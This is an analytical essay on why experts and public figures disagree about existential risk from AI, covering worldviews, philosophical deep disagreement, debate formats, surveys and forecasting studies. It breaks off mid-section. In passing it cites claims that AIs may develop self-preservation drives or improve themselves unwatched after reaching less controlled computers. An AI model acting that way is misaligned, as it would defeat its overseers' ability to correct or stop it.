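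Academic writers do not agree on what "AI" means. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers about existential risk from AI. Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people, often through the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. Others meant a machine that was conscious or knew it could die. A reader who thinks machines cannot be conscious might reject the warnings in those papers and assume the same objection applies to Yudkowsky's argument, which requires only a machine that plans well.

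Bareis and colleagues criticize the whole literature as speculative, and they left out the blogs and books where much of the debate has taken place. They show that scholars use the word loosely, but we cannot tell from their review how often this caused opponents to misunderstand each other.

Narayanan and Kapoor had to explain in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, what they meant by "normal." They meant that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that its effects would be small or easy to predict. They expected many surprises, as there had been with cars and social media. They admitted that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they wanted to signal an alternative to the view of AI as an exception.

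Some readers warmed to the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote it, found this a strange reason to agree, because they had predicted that AI would change society slowly even if its abilities kept improving fast. How well a single model performed was therefore not evidence for or against their view.

### Why a sentence can look foolish out of context

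A careful speaker could fix the problems described so far by defining a few terms, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the difficulty goes deeper. They describe "AI as normal technology" and "AI as impending superintelligence" as two worldviews. Each worldview is what they call a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, and predictions that support one another. Someone who reads a sentence from one worldview with the assumptions of the other will think its writer is clueless.

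In its best example, "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", answered that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting. He saw no reason to think that they had happened to reach the limit of forecasting skill.

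Narayanan and Kapoor thought this missed their point, because they had argued at length that human ability comes more from mastery of tools than from biology. They asked whether Alexander thought they were suggesting that a time traveller from the savanna could predict today's elections. After reading his reply several times, they still could not work out exactly where they disagreed with him.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "human". AI has plenty of room to outperform a person forecasting unaided. It has less room to outperform a trained team with good polls and computers, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that progress in AI will often improve such a team too. But the two sides could agree in advance on who is in the team and which tools it may use, and then compare its record with an AI's. They would need to settle the tools first because a team that could copy the best AI's forecasts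 would rarely do much worse than that AI.

The two sides may find it harder to agree on which questions deserve an answer. The "AI 2027" team often asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, and they answered that it would look much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they declined to give a detailed scenario because they think people's choices could lead to very different futures. They also see their view as partly a recommendation about how to treat AI. Their opponents saw the missing scenario as a weakness, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought that writing one made sense only within the other worldview.

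This may be a good reason not to write a story about 2045, but it is not a reason to avoid saying how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks many futures are possible can still give each a probability, as Shah did when he argued against having a mainline.

The beliefs within each worldview may also be less closely connected than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They warn that people who mix the two worldviews risk contradicting themselves, but they also say that their arguments about the economy barely overlap with their arguments about safety, and that someone can consistently accept one set without the other. A reader could therefore agree that AI will spread slowly through the economy and still fear that people will eventually lose control of it. If so, opponents can discuss a worldview one part at a time.

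### Fogelin's deep disagreements

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005; first published 1985), the philosopher Robert Fogelin asked what makes an ordinary argument possible. He imagined two people planning a shopping trip. One wants to buy the fish last, and the other wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream does not melt. They can argue because both know the local roads and neither wants rotten fish or melted ice cream. People also need shared ways to settle questions of fact. Two baseball fans who disagree about a player's statistics can settle the disagreement by looking them up only if both trust the record book.

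In what Fogelin calls a deep disagreement, people lack this shared background because their basic principles clash. They may be unbiased, consistent and precise, and have answered all the usual criticisms. They may even accept the same facts, as opponents in the abortion debate can agree on when a fetus's heartbeat begins. The source of their dispute is a whole system of beliefs and ways of thinking that support one another. Fogelin concluded that no rational procedure could resolve such a dispute. He did not think deep disagreements were common, however, and warned that a heated or stubborn disagreement need not be deep.

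Narayanan and Kapoor say something similar about worldviews but draw a milder conclusion. They think communicating across worldviews is hard, and they have kept working with their opponents to find indicators that might help decide between the two views. Fogelin would not expect people in a deep disagreement to agree on such indicators.

Other philosophers doubted that such disagreements are so hopeless. Larry Wright, who co-wrote a reply in 2005, distinguished Fogelin's modest claim that argument cannot settle some disputes from his more radical claim that no rational method can. This matters for AI because people who cannot persuade each other may still learn from events. For example, the deep learning revolution changed Yudkowsky's views, but he did not remember Christiano's arguments on the subject changing them.

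Richard Feldman proposed that both sides should suspend judgment when the evidence favours neither. The issue would stay open, but they would no longer hold different beliefs about it. Henderson (2020) answers in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* that this is a rather superficial way to resolve a dispute, and that Fogelin was asking whether the two sides could find substantial common ground.

Feldman's advice is also hard to apply to probabilities. People can decline to say whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but they still need a rough probability to decide how much to spend on preventing one. To meet halfway between 25 percent and 0.1 percent, the two medians from the 2023 collaboration, they would first have to agree on what "halfway" means. The ordinary average is about 12.6 percent, but dividing the higher figure and multiplying the lower one by the same factor until they meet gives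 about 1.6 percent.

Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, accepted that some disputes can't be resolved rationally but thought that such a dispute could be about a single proposition instead of a whole system of beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with the AI Futures Project may depend heavily on one such proposition, that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. Someone who believes this will care much less about how fast AI improves itself than someone who denies it. But this disagreement may be resolvable, since people can study what is slowing AI down.

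Most of the recorded disputes do not seem deep in Fogelin's sense. Hanson and Yudkowsky started from substantial common ground. Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to a clash of basic principles when they argued about whether a theory needs successful predictions. Even they had enough in common to argue for days, though too little to settle it.

### What a study of podcast guests found

If opponents mainly misunderstand each other's words, their arguments should often diverge over definitions. Koçak and colleagues tested where arguments diverge by having language models analyse the Lex Fridman Podcast from its start in 2018 to March 2026. They covered 493 episodes except for two that were unavailable. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their work and made the final decision.

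The models first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. From these summaries they extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises that supported them. They included premises that the guest had left unsaid but that the argument needed. They then sorted the premises into five types:

- A causal premise is about what leads to what. Yudkowsky said, for example, that an AI that reached less closely controlled computers could improve itself without anyone watching.
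- A forecast is about what will happen, such as LeCun's claim that superintelligence will emerge gradually.
- A factual premise is about the present or the past. One of Yudkowsky's was that developers train AI on computers connected to the internet.
- An evaluative premise is about what is good, bad or required. The models put the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof of extraordinary claims in this group.
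- A definitional premise is about what a word covers. Andreessen's view that untestable claims are not science is an example.

Next, the models paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by other guests, producing 9,182 pairs. They dropped a pair if one person could hold both conclusions, because the two guests did not contradict each other. They searched the remaining 82 percent for conflicting premises.

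Finally, they separated root disagreements from the disagreements that followed from them. For example, two guests may disagree about whether safety measures can keep up with AI because they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually. If settling the disagreement about gradual improvement would also settle the one about safety measures, only the disagreement about gradual improvement is a root. The table compares the types of root disagreement with the types of premise that guests used.

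| Type | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Only one root disagreement in 25 was about a definition. Guests rarely used definitions, and they disagreed about them roughly as often as that would predict. They disagreed about causes and forecasts much more often than expected, and about present facts only half as often as expected. The most common pessimistic account was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans, while the most common optimistic account was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. People who hold these views expect different things to happen, though they may also define their terms differently.

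When Koçak and colleagues applied the method to arguments about AI companions and human relationships, definitions made up about 10 percent of the root disagreements but only 4 percent of the premises. Guests argued, for instance, about what counts as genuine human connection. The sample of arguments was small enough that this difference could be due to chance, but it is some evidence that the models could detect disputes about definitions.

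The 4 percent figure for existential risk could still be too low. The models dropped 18 percent of the pairs, which removed the cases where guests were most obviously talking about different things. The summaries may also have hidden some differences, since a model that rewrites two guests' views in similar language can make them seem to mean the same thing by "AGI". And most of the guests never debated each other. If they had, they might have noticed that they were using a word differently, or created new confusions like those in Toronto.

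Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check how the models had classified the disagreements. DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict about three-quarters of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type in 85 percent of cases. The 9,182 pairs are not all independent evidence, because they come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Errors of this size could shift the percentages a good deal, but they would have to be heavily skewed in one direction to make definitions the leading cause.

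The study is a weaker test of the claim about worldviews. The five types do not include disagreements about what counts as good evidence, so Koçak and colleagues had to put these under other types. The chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom differed over whether it is valid to assign probabilities to such risks at all, and the researchers counted this as evaluative. Andreessen and Yudkowsky differed over whether arguments for existential risk can be tested, which the models classified as factual. A clash of worldviews could therefore show up as several smaller disagreements of different types. The study does make it unlikely that shared definitions would bring the opponents to agree on most points.

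### Whether sceptics have simply not read the arguments

People can also fail to share a vocabulary because one side has never learned it. Field surveyed 111 AI experts on how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. In the detailed results, 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name, about 16 percent knew a little about it, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract is therefore wrong to state that only 21 percent had heard of it.

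The experts who knew these ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it.

The link is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety and work in it. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from a single fellowship programme, and only about one in ten of the people Field contacted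 replied.

Experts could also believe the idea without knowing its name. Although most of them were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Their opinions hardly changed after Field gave them a short text to read, whether the text was a warning about AI or an ordinary news article. If sceptics lacked only the basic argument, one would expect reading it to have had more effect, though a few pages may be too little to teach a new way of thinking.

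Field found that opinions came in clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think it would have no goals of its own and that warnings were overblown. Others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of bundles, but Field counted two beliefs as connected even if their correlation was only 0.25, so many experts must have held some beliefs from each cluster.

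Unfamiliarity with the arguments cannot explain much of the disagreement between the people in the main debates, though it might explain why an engineer who has never thought about AI safety dismisses it. After the Toronto event, someone suggested that Mitchell might not know the key arguments, and Byrnes replied that Mitchell had already written about some of them. Hanson, Shah and Carlsmith knew their opponents' arguments well and were far less worried than Yudkowsky or Soares.

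## Audiences, employers and the incentives of public debate

A debater who is persuaded by an opponent's argument may still have reasons not to admit it. One who tells an audience "you have raised my estimate of the risk from 1 percent to 5 percent" has learned something, but many listeners will conclude that the debater lost. If so, the recorded debates may have produced little agreement because they rewarded people for winning.

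Incentives could limit agreement in recorded debates in two ways. First, speakers might change their minds without saying so, which would make part of the disagreement only apparent. For example, two debaters might privately move to the same middle estimate but repeat their old ones on stage. Second, speakers might not change their minds at all, because someone planning the next reply has little attention left to consider whether the last objection was right. The disagreement would then be real, and the debate would help sustain it.

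### What the Toronto format rewarded

Debate organisers need people who will disagree. For the June 2023 debate in Toronto, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, Munk Debates booked Bengio and Tegmark to argue for and LeCun and Mitchell to argue against. Mitchell's position was already known. In February 2021 she had debated the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the same organisers, on whether the quest for "true AI" is one of the great existential risks of our time, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). Undecided people can change their minds most easily, but an organiser who wants a lively argument has little reason to invite them.

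The scoring discourages concessions. The audience votes before and after the debate, and the team that gains votes wins, so a speaker who grants that an opponent has a good point risks losing votes.

Speakers can still admit mistakes under these conditions. Bengio said in Toronto that he had expected superhuman AI to be a long way off until ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. But he was responding to new technology, which is probably easier than conceding a point to an opponent on stage. The admission also helped his side, because people who have changed their minds are persuasive advocates for their new view.

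The speakers also had little time. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that each had six minutes to open and a brief rebuttal, then all four shared about 40 minutes of discussion before their closing statements. A speaker who used the opening to present Carlsmith's six premises would have had a minute for each. Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, thought that newcomers probably found their reasoning hard to follow, and that everyone already knew Mitchell's point that people have always feared technology.

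Short claims can help either side. A commenter wished that Bengio or Tegmark had answered the charge that AI risks are science fiction with "Sci-fi risks? You mean, like, nuclear weapons in the 1930s?" It is a good line, but it gives listeners no reason to think that AI resembles nuclear weapons more than it resembles the many inventions that never worked.

Some formats put more pressure on speakers. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk and puts the chance of catastrophe at about 50 percent, held a live debate at the Less Online conference in 2026. He took challengers from the audience and allowed 15 minutes per topic, as he explains in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*. Once half the audience had raised their flags, the challenger had to give way to the next person. A challenger whose best argument took five minutes to set up had to keep the audience entertained until then.

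Von Wendt's lessons from Toronto show how easily people start to treat such a debate as a contest. He suggested pairing Bengio with somebody more extreme, such as Yudkowsky, because LeCun had seemed moderate next to Mitchell. A more extreme partner may help win a vote, but would not make Bengio's case any stronger.

### How little the Toronto vote can show

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion and 33 percent disagreed. Asked by the organisers, 92 percent said the debate could change their minds, a figure the moderator later called extraordinary. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. Von Wendt first saw a result of 61 to 39, and a commenter then copied an updated tally of 64 to 36 from the organisers' page. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the swing as 3 points and names the sceptics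 as the winners.

A three-point change is too small to support much of a conclusion. Outside observers could not tell how many people had answered the email. Even if 1,000 randomly chosen listeners had replied, the margin of error would have been about 3 points either way, and people who choose to answer an email are not a random sample.

Munk Debates also reported that only 3 percent had changed their opinions, but this confuses a net change with the number of people who switched. If a tenth of each camp changed sides, 6.7 of every 100 listeners would stop supporting the motion and 3.3 would start supporting it. The motion would lose 3.4 points even though ten people had changed their minds. The sceptics would win that vote without having argued any better than their opponents, because their opponents started with more supporters.

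The true shift could also have been larger. Von Wendt counted raised hands among the people visible behind the stage in the video and found almost a tie. But they were a small part of the hall, and he had no count of their votes at the start.

The vote also did not measure whether the four speakers changed their minds, and their starting estimates were not comparable. Tegmark put the risk above 10 percent. LeCun compared it to the risk from an asteroid, which Tegmark took to be 1 in 100 million, and Mitchell declined to give a number. Bengio had mentioned a range of 10 to 50 percent, but he explained in a comment on von Wendt's post that this was the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

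### An audience that did move

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. After his 13-minute talk, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave to the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

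The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which makes the change look bigger than it was. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, because 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Another 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

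How much people changed their views depended on how much they said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

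The two experts who lowered their estimates are weak evidence of a trend, since two people who change their minds at random would both move down one time in four. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the objections. Kestin asked whether language models might understand human values relatively well because they learn from human writing.

This was a friendly audience. Its members had chosen to hear a talk with that title, and their median estimate was already 50 percent before it started. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5 percent. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to report a higher risk just after hearing him argue for it, even in an anonymous poll.

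The design has other weaknesses. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk did not convince them, the matched answers overstate its effect. The second survey came right after the talk, so it cannot show whether anyone still held their new view a month later. Earlier familiarity was measured only after the talk, when someone impressed by it may have decided that they had known very little.

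If the pattern is real, it counts against the idea that reputation stops people from updating. The experts answered anonymously, so changing their views would not have hurt their reputations, yet eight of the ten didn't change them. A simpler explanation is that they had heard the arguments before. A commenter on von Wendt's post described a similar experience after the Toronto debate. The commenter thought the sceptics had the best points but still moved towards Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had said only things the commenter already knew and agreed with.

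The talk also created a disagreement within its audience. Newcomers and people who knew the subject well gave similar estimates beforehand, but afterwards the newcomers tended to give higher ones. An event can persuade much of its audience while increasing disagreement among them.

### How an audience shaped Yudkowsky's arguments

Listeners can influence which possibilities a speaker thinks about. In his second log with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that his root mistake in the old debate with Hanson was letting himself be influenced by an audience that was "nodding along very seriously to Robin's arguments" (Ngo and Yudkowsky). He had concentrated on how Hanson might be right and how to persuade the audience, and he thought he had given too little attention to how reality might be even further from Hanson's view than his own was.

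That direction mattered once deep learning took off. Yudkowsky said that if he had argued with someone who expected AI to arrive sooner, he might have focused on that subject and had a chance to be explicitly wrong about it.

A sincere debater who is willing to concede points and wants to answer every objection will still spend most of the time on those that the opponent raises and the audience likes. After years of this, the debater may have excellent replies to one kind of critic and have hardly considered any other. Similarly, a sceptic who has spent a decade answering the concerned side's stories of sudden takeover may have thought less about a slow loss of control.

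Yudkowsky was looking back more than a decade later, and blaming the audience's influence is a milder criticism than blaming the theory. But he did present it as his own error.

### Employers who said no

At the end of 2022, Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried to repeat the MIRI chats with a wider group. It invited some independent researchers and people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and several other organisations, giving priority to staff at the companies trying to build AGI. It hoped to publish most of the discussions. Participants could edit their transcripts or veto publication, and Conjecture promised strict moderation of comments.

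Most of the people Conjecture contacted were very interested, but after asking their employers, many said their organisations would not approve of them sharing their positions publicly. When Conjecture paused the project, it had two discussions ready to publish, one with Christiano and one with Wentworth. A third, with somebody at DeepMind, was still waiting for approval. OpenAI strongly recommended that one of its researchers not publish a fourth, and it stayed private.

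The discussions that Conjecture could release were with people outside the large AI companies, so the public record probably contains too little from the researchers who know most about the newest systems. It is unclear whether this makes the two sides look further apart, because the silent employees may have been more worried than their employers wanted to admit, or less worried than the people who did speak. Conjecture also thought its standing in the field had been too low to attract enough participants, so a more prestigious host might have received fewer refusals.

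A commenter guessed that nervous lawyers and personnel departments were a likelier cause than real fear of leaking technical secrets. Conjecture saw public statements as small commitments that keep people honest, because it is harder to take inconsistent positions in public than in private. The same commitments can make people reluctant to change a position even when they have good reasons to. An employer may reasonably worry about both effects, since journalists can quote an employee's estimate for years after the employee has abandoned it.

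Silence can also mislead people who treat it as evidence. In July 2025, Shapira interviewed Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. Robins had lowered his estimate of the risk partly because AI developers and government officials, who would be the first to see trouble coming, seemed calm. That inference depends on how freely alarmed insiders can speak. Suppose that calm insiders always keep quiet. If 90 percent of alarmed insiders would speak up, silence reduces by 90 percent the odds that an insider is alarmed. If only 10 percent would speak up because employers discourage the rest, silence reduces those odds by only 10 percent.

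A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) called his earlier argument politically naive. Insiders were also speaking out much more by then. He mentions a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including members of their leadership, asked the US government to help pace progress across the industry. Signing a statement alongside one's bosses is much safer than debating alone, but the number of signatories does suggest that fear of employers explains less of the silence now than it did in 2022.

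Employment cannot explain scepticism in general. Von Wendt wondered whether LeCun's optimism came from his job as Meta's chief AI scientist. But Mitchell, who worked at the Santa Fe Institute, and Hanson, who worked at a university, were also sceptical, and neither had to answer to an AI company.

### Guests who changed their numbers on air

Shapira's podcast, Doom Debates, offers a more direct test. He asks guests for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and often asks again at the end. Their answers rarely change, and one chapter of Shapira's *Rationalist Podcasts Unite* is titled "Why guests never change their minds (and the one who did)". But since mid-2025, several guests have changed their answers.

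Robins raised his estimate of the probability of disaster from 3.4 to 8.4 percent during his episode. He had first estimated the probabilities of the steps that would lead to disaster and got about 37.5 percent. This seemed far too high to him, so he multiplied it by three discount factors, for the long record of failed doomsday predictions, the low estimates of superforecasters and the calm of insiders. These factors were originally 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6. Robins changed them to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 after Shapira had challenged them for half an hour, partly by reading out endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's book from former security officials.

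Shapira compared this to a jump from 50 percent to more than 80 or 90, but the odds grew less than threefold, and the same factor would take someone from 50 percent to about 74. It was still real convergence, on the record, with the person who had made the arguments.

Robins's later article makes the debate's effect harder to judge. His new figure was 17.42 percent, and he measured the rise from his original 3.38 percent without mentioning the 8 percent he had announced on the podcast. His estimate for the steps had risen only to 42.2 percent, which would have given 3.8 percent with his original discounts. Nearly all the increase came from dropping two of the three discounts and giving the superforecasters less weight. Shapira had attacked those discounts on air, so his arguments may have continued to influence Robins for months. Robins thanks Shapira for the list of steps and the invitation,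 but does not credit him with the change.

Another guest, the political streamer Steven Bonnell, known as Destiny, had no firm view when he appeared in February 2026. In *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, he first gave Shapira an estimate of less than 1 percent for human extinction from any cause in the next hundred years. At the end he raised his figure to 5 percent for AI doom within twenty years. Shapira cheered and told him that 5 percent was the lower edge of what Shapira considers the "sane zone". About five minutes later, Destiny said that his views were still conceptually much the same.

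That exchange suggests that an incentive can also work the other way, since a guest who likes the host and has no reputation at stake on the question may give a higher number out of politeness. Destiny said that a serious hacking incident or a physically destructive one would really change his estimate, and he expected it to rise by 20 or 30 points almost at once.

The economist Noah Smith had much more to lose, since he had published his views on AI and had debated Shapira in December 2025. A few months later he came back to say that his estimate of the probability of doom had risen about tenfold, as Shapira records in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. Smith said AI agents had made him realize what a powerful system might do for a malicious person, and he now feared that someone would tell such agents to design a deadly virus. He also said he had spent too long on the scenario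 Yudkowsky wanted people to consider, in which a superintelligence kills everyone for its own reasons. He still considered that scenario very unlikely.

Smith moved towards Shapira's number while rejecting the argument behind it, but his earlier and later figures are for different events. In December he had put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent, and he thought he would have put the collapse of civilisation at about 1 percent. His new figure of 10 percent was for either event. When Shapira suggested 5 percent for a disaster from which humanity could never recover, Smith said he had no useful number to give. It is therefore unclear how much his estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe had changed.

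In another episode, from December 2025, the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt began as an optimist but admitted that he had not considered some of Shapira's counterarguments and revised his beliefs during the conversation, according to Doom Debates' *Nobel Prizewinner SWAYED by My AI Doom Argument* (2025). Smith and Levitt were both used to public life, so prominent people can evidently change their minds on a recorded show, at least when the host celebrates them for it.

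All four of these guests moved towards the host's view, and he put the change in each episode's title. Viewers are therefore more likely to hear about these shifts than about the many guests whose estimates stayed the same. A sceptical host who did the same might collect an equally impressive list of guests who had become less worried.

Other organisers have made self-criticism part of the rules. In *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy*, the two speakers argued normally at first, then had to present the strongest version of each other's views, attack their own arguments and look for a synthesis. Because the format requires self-criticism, speakers can do it without embarrassment. But listeners cannot easily tell whether a speaker has changed their mind or is just following the rules.

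### Debates without an audience

Opponents did not agree much more readily in private, as they should have if audiences and employers were the main obstacle. The forecasters in the 2023 collaboration argued for eight weeks with no audience and without their names in print, and the two groups still barely converged. The experts at Harvard could have changed their answers without anybody knowing.

The 2021 chats fall in between, since the participants had no crowd in the room but knew that strangers might read every line. Ngo reported in writing that Yudkowsky had moved him about 15 percent of the way toward his view. He was apparently not too embarrassed to admit this shift, which was larger than that of most of the anonymous forecasters.

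Someone who blames incentives could answer that a forecaster whose friends all work on AI safety, or whose colleagues all laugh at it, may find it uncomfortable to change sides even on an anonymous form. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation much harder to test, because an observer can't tell whether an anonymous person refused to move because of their friends or because the argument was weak. If the explanation is right, people with few ties to either side should also converge more easily. Robins and Destiny fit that prediction, but they had also thought less about the question than most debaters, and the Harvard survey suggests that this alone could have made them easier to persuade.

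## Forecasting experiments that gave opponents weeks to persuade each other

The two forecasting studies give the most direct evidence of how far argument moves people on AI risk, because they recorded people's estimates before and after the discussions. Participants in the 2022 tournament considered many threats to humanity, while those in the 2023 collaboration had eight weeks to discuss AI alone.

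### The 2022 tournament

The 169 forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked in four stages, first forecasting alone and then refining their numbers and reasons in teams. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to see who was right, so on the long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers. They also gave prizes for good written reasons.

Four months of trying to persuade each other produced almost no convergence on AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological threats, but by a much smaller margin.

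Karger and colleagues suggested a reason in the abstract of their 2025 paper, listed on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page. They think participants may have looked mainly for evidence that confirmed their views, because they ran little risk of embarrassment over events so far away. The forecasters most worried about AI gave extreme answers about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people would be. However, someone who sincerely believes AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would also give extreme forecasts only for the distant future. The superforecasters ran just as little risk of embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100, so the explanation should apply to them too if it is right.

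The blogger Scott Alexander, a critic of the tournament, suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. One participant reported that team discussions had tailed off. Another had spent so much time on a forum where people take AI risk seriously that he was unprepared to explain why he thought AI was underhyped. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2023 study partly to test these explanations.

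### Eight weeks on one question

For the sceptical group, the institute chose eleven people who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. For the concerned group, it wanted people who would probably put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

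The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on why this could be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. Moderators guided about 35 of the calls and stepped in on the forum a few times when people became combative.

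### How much the estimates moved

The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. How much the groups converged depends on how one measures the gap between their medians.

| | Start | End | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Gap in doublings of the odds | 8.4 | 7.7 | 8% |

Percentage points almost ignore the sceptics. They could have tripled their median estimate and changed the gap by only a fifth of a point.

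Odds reflect movement on both sides. A probability of 25 percent means odds of 1 to 3, and 0.1 percent means odds of 1 to 999, so the concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start. By the end they were 208 times as high. Since evidence multiplies a person's odds, we can measure the gap by how many pieces of evidence a sceptic would need to match the concerned group if each piece doubled their odds. That number fell from 8.4 to 7.7, so the gap closed by only 8 percent on this scale, which statisticians call log-odds.

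The averages show a slightly different pattern. The concerned group's mean fell by about 5 percentage points, but the sceptics' mean moved away from their opponents', falling from 0.54 to 0.46 percent, because the two sceptics with the highest estimates lowered them.

Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six credited the political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention. One of the three went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because many of the field's leading figures had signed a public statement about the risk. Another, who was pleasantly surprised by how seriously people were taking the danger, went from 25 to 20 percent. This person held the concerned group's median estimate at both the start and the end, so that change accounts for the whole fall in the group's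 median.

A fourth participant had learned that the record of extinctions after modern humans appeared was less bleak than they had thought. A fifth did credit the forum, where discussions had made them expect more strongly that an AI takeover would not quickly kill everyone. This lowered their estimate from 65 to 55 percent because the study counted only extinction or collapse. If the definition had included a permanent loss of human control, the same change of mind might not have lowered it. The sixth gave no reason.

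Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. Some responded to the arguments. One went from 0.4 to 1.1 percent, partly after deciding that an AI might have no connection with people. Another said on a call that events in the next seven years had perhaps a 50 percent chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that anyone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now, and multiplied theirs by ten, to one in ten million.

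The study had no comparison group that followed the news without talking to opponents, so nobody can tell how much of this small convergence came from the discussions. Rosenberg and colleagues called the convergence mild in their 2024 report, but in the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, "Belief updating in AI-risk debates" (Risk Analysis, 2025), they wrote that neither group changed its long-term estimates.

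### Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed

The institute's recruitment probably made convergence less likely. The sceptics had already spent four months in a tournament about persuasion, and anyone it had moved well above 1 percent would not have qualified. The concerned participants knew the subject well and had probably heard many of the usual objections. Less committed people, such as the newcomers at Soares's Harvard talk, might have moved further.

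The concerned group also came partly from one funder's contacts, so it does not represent everyone who worries about AI. Its highest starting estimate was 65 percent, well below Yudkowsky's near-certainty. With eleven people in each group, a single person can determine the median, as one did here. The study is good evidence that long, friendly discussion can fail to bring committed opponents closer to agreement, but poor evidence about how often such discussion would fail with other people.

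### Could they explain each other's arguments?

If the tournament's critics were right, people who spent long enough on the arguments should have moved closer together. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side and compared the answers.

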